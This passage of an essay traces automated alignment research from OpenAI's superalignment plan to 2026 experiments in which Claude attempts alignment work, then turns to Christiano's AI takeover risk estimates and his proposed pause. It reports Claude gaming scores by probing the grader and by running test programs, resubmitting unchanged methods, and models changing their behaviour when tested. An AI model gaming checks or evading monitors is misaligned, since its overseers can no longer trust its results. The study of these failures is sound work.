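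He also saw AI that can automate research as a possible danger in itself. The laboratory that owned such a system, or anyone who stole it, could quickly use it to build a more powerful one. He wanted strict security around it, with internal controls that would hold even if the system tried to get around them. An automated alignment researcher would need many of the same abilities as such a system.

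### Is a useful helper already dangerous?

OpenAI had raised this objection itself in a 2022 statement, warning that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to be much help if people hadn't properly aligned them. Filan pressed Leike on the point, arguing that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that a system that can do all this sounds dangerous. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if people had already learned to align it.

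Leike answered that aligning superintelligence would still require much more, including far greater confidence than a set of experiments can give. On the danger, he said nobody could predict which abilities would appear first. He wanted to measure how well models lie and how well they could copy themselves out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much they help. He also thought the helper would not need long-term goals. It could do small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could combine the results.

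Filan saw a tension between this and automating 99.9 per cent of the work, since choosing the next experiment well requires an idea of where the whole project is going. Leike replied that people could describe the larger goal in their instructions and reward the system for suggestions that looked good to them, without waiting years for the results. This is process-based supervision, and it has the weakness Christiano described, because the system is rewarded only for directions that people recognise as good.

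In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, another critic praised the commitment but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike's best answer is that the first AI helper only needs to be safe while doing a narrow job under close supervision, though this is less convincing for later, more capable helpers.

Christiano was fairly optimistic about delegating at least one kind of work to AI. He told Patel that if people found an interpretability method that worked but took enormous labour, AI could probably do the labour, provided the job could be split into pieces small enough for people to handle. His own group was looking for a method that wouldn't require dividing the work this way. It wanted a mathematical account of why a model behaves well, so that a computer could detect when the usual reason no longer applied. He gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance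 of full success.

### The first paper and the end of the team

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on 14 December 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). Collin Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger model. They couldn't test this on superhuman AI, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included.

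They then measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90 per cent, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels scores 75 per cent, the training has closed half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. When the researchers changed the training to let it keep its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80 per cent and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which RLHF depends on. Simple training recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap on that task.

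The experiment showed that a strong model doesn't always copy its supervisor's mistakes. But human mistakes may be harder to ignore than GPT-2's, because a superhuman system could learn to predict them very well. GPT-4 also had no reason to hide what it knew, so the result is weak evidence about a system that is trying to deceive its supervisor.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent.

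OpenAI closed the team before building an automated researcher, so no one had been able to try the plan's central idea. Leike had told Filan that GPT-4 wasn't smart enough to be much use in alignment research. The episode is better evidence about the competition for resources than about the idea itself. The plan needed a company to keep giving alignment a large share of its computing power while also developing products, and OpenAI didn't do so for even a year.

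Leike moved to Anthropic, where he kept working on alignment. He later told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models weren't really superhuman yet.

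## AI systems begin to do the research, and Christiano asks for a slowdown

By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that improves AI. In November, METR, which tests AI systems, published a report on how far AI was automating research inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) took the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away, and thought AI would probably automate and speed up AI research dramatically in 2027.

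AI agents could also attempt long research projects from start to finish, but according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), they still got the best results working with human researchers.

### Experiments in automated alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the problem from the superalignment team's first paper, training a strong model under a weaker one. They scored the results the same way. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best result closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then ran their own experiments, sharing findings and code, and closed 97 per cent within five days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

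One of Claude's methods estimated which of the weak model's labels were wrong by giving the strong model the same question in several wordings and comparing its answers with the weak model's label. It then trained the strong model on the corrected labels. This closed 78 per cent of the gap between the small models in the experiment. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they hadn't found the right way to elicit the larger model's opinions.

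Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. It couldn't see the correct answers, but it could submit predictions as often as it liked and see their scores. It worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. In a test about judging computer programs, it ran the programs instead. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and Claude found new ones after they blocked the old ones. This is a mild case of the problem Christiano had warned of with outcome-based supervision.

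The researchers could still catch these tricks. They spent far less time understanding and verifying Claude's solutions than they would have spent inventing them, which supports Christiano's 2022 claim about checking, at least for problems with a clear score. They expected that rewarding AI only for results would lead to solutions that are harder to verify.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried problems closer to everyday alignment. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or stating something the model knows to be false. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored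 zero if it failed to improve the result on even one. The researchers kept one more test hidden from Claude, and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Claude's top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. For seven of them, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. Claude overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, Claude did no better when it started from a human idea than when it chose its own.

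A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that Claude wasn't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate gives little reassurance about a system that does try hard.

They also tried something close to the handovers in iterated amplification. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods. In about 60 hours it brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is encouraging evidence that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training,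 and people had chosen the ten problems in advance, so Sonnet 5 had no score to improve for a problem nobody had thought of.

### What people can delegate now

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, direct work on particular models, and conceptual research. In a project to make a model honest, empirical research might compare three training methods to see which produces the fewest lies on a test. Direct work might involve searching a million training examples and removing those that reward flattery. Conceptual research would examine whether a model that passes the test is honest or has only recognised that it is being tested.

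AI can already do much of the empirical research, as both experiments show. Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up this automation, because it requires largely the same abilities as capabilities research and will arrive with those abilities anyway. AI can also do some direct alignment work, such as auditing training data or watching a model during training. How far people can rely on AI for this depends on how well aligned it already is. The Anthropic researcher evhub thought most language models of the time were pretty well aligned, but was still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

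Conceptual research is harder to hand over because nobody has a reliable measure of progress in it. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests as conceptual research, since people have to decide what alignment means before they can measure it. *Aligning Autoresearch* supports this division. It examined how people direct AI agents that design new tests, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. That is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas didn't help, because in their experiment people had already chosen the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents aren't good enough at finding where an AI system has cheated.

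*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how delegation could fail even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. In its scenario, a laboratory gradually hands research over to AI agents, which eventually produce a safety case, an argument that a new model is safe. The argument depends on judgements that are hard to check, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. People make mistakes in these judgements too, but AI agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each had a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases, whereas five copies of one model with a shared blind spot could all miss it once in five.

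More empirical research doesn't correct such a mistake, and can make it worse. Cotton-Barratt warns that if people's measures of alignment are poor, using AI to improve those measures could be worse than simply following the training process that people think most likely to work. He thinks that automating conceptual research well would leave the alignment problem "approximately done". The main purpose of automating the other two kinds of research is to avoid catastrophe for long enough to do that.

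This is relevant to Christiano's claim, in disagreement 7, that AI would speed up alignment research as well as capabilities research. So far AI has been most useful in the part of alignment research that most resembles capabilities research. Chen and colleagues expect even this part to slow down, because harder alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days on end, so each experiment will take much longer. Feedback is also easier to get on capabilities than on alignment.

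### Christiano's warnings in autumn 2026

Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety and security committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.

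He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. AI might soon be able to do all AI research by itself, and every improvement in training would then also improve the AI doing the research. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He thought that within six months of reaching that point, AI might improve its own methods more than people had in the almost ten years since they invented the transformer, the basic design of today's language models.

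His other reason was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward. Researchers had long suspected that this could lead agents to seek power and hide what they had done, and Christiano took recent incidents as a sign that the danger was no longer only theoretical. He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment. He wanted developers to reduce these risks by "slowing development as necessary", among other measures.

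Two months later he sounded more urgent. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said the odds were "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He also thought there was a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

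He warned in the lectures that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and change their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This weakens the evidence from audits like the one Sonnet 5 used. Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this by rejecting training that made the model more aware of being tested.

In a second interview with Patel on 16 November (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. It is hard to tell how far his estimate of the risk had moved since September, because the 4 per cent he gave then is already closer, as a ratio, to 10 than to 1.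 But his expectations about timing had changed a great deal since 2022, when he put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at about 15 per cent.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to a METR finding about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, which was that AI development "itself is increasingly automated".

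The mathematical results show that AI can do original research when a proof or calculation can confirm whether it has succeeded. They are weaker evidence that AI can do conceptual alignment research, where success is harder to verify. AI could therefore cause an intelligence explosion without becoming equally good at making it safe.

### Hoping to find the solution on the way

Christiano is less comfortable with delegation than he was in 2021. According to Patel's summary, he expects that grading AI systems' work better and fixing the ways they cheat will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

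Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes delegating alignment research to AI systems as the closest thing to a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic have. In Häggström's paraphrase, Christiano thinks things will probably end badly if the AI systems don't think of something clever that people haven't. So Christiano still expects laboratories to delegate the research, but he doesn't say this makes it safe to go ahead.

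Several approaches can have good odds together even if each has low odds alone. If three approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 78 per cent. If all three depended on people recognising a good argument, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance would be closer to 40 per cent. Laboratories would also have to know which approach had worked before relying on it.

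An intelligence explosion would supply an enormous amount of AI labour but leave little time to check what it produced. In 2021 Christiano expected the transition to take a few years, but in 2026 he thought the main part might take months and that people would quite likely lose control of the systems during it. AI would have to find the missing idea before then, while its work was still trustworthy and people could still follow it. Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2022, but there would now be much less time to solve it.

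### Stopping work on algorithms

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secret. He told Patel this as a private citizen, not on behalf of OpenAI's board. This position goes further than his September statement, which asked developers to slow down as necessary.

His argument is mainly about theft. During an intelligence explosion, a company may see its models getting out of control and want to slow down. If a rival (China, in Patel's version) can steal the models or the methods for building them, slowing down could hand over the lead, and the company may feel that it has to keep going. Improving algorithms before fixing security therefore makes it harder for the company to stop later.

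Algorithms are especially easy to steal because they are just information. If a company finds a way to train equally good models with a third of the computing power, a rival with a third as many chips could catch up by copying the method. Building the missing chips would take years. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve.

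A pause would also address the weakness in his 2022 claim that AI speeds up both fields, though this isn't the reason he gives for pausing. In the earlier example, where AI made both fields four times as fast, alignment was still four work-years short when danger arrived. If alignment research continued at full speed, a one-year pause just before that point would be long enough to finish the remaining work. Without AI help, the pause would have to last four years.

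This suggests pausing later, when AI can do more alignment research per month. That is a good objection to stopping now. Christiano answers that companies may not be able to stop later if someone can steal their work, but this depends on security staying poor. A company that could fix its security in six months while continuing its research might prefer to pause when AI help is most valuable. But with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, waiting six months is a considerable risk.

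It would also be hard to decide which work has to stop. Researchers developed the training algorithm RLHF for alignment, and it made language models much more useful. A company could describe almost any improvement in training as alignment research, while a strict ban would block some methods that make models safer. Capabilities could also keep growing as companies bought more chips. A pause by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would give other developers time to catch up, though they would have less new work to copy.

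wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause could end progress towards superintelligence altogether. Rapid progress depends on huge investments, which depend in turn on investors expecting more of it. If a pause broke that momentum, companies might struggle to raise the money again, and AI would improve only as fast as chips do. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

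This is a stronger argument against an open-ended halt than against Christiano's proposal. Companies could still sell their existing models and buy chips during a six-to-twelve-month pause, and a deadline tied to security would give investors some idea of when research would resume. Investors might still lose confidence if the deadline kept moving. The argument also depends on the risk being moderate, but Christiano put the chance of takeover within three years at about 50% if development continued at full speed.

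Jurkovic wants outside organisations to prepare for a pause by measuring how much AI research is automated and how companies divide their computing power. Such measurements could help each company check that the other had stopped, and show how much computing power went to alignment research during the pause. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.
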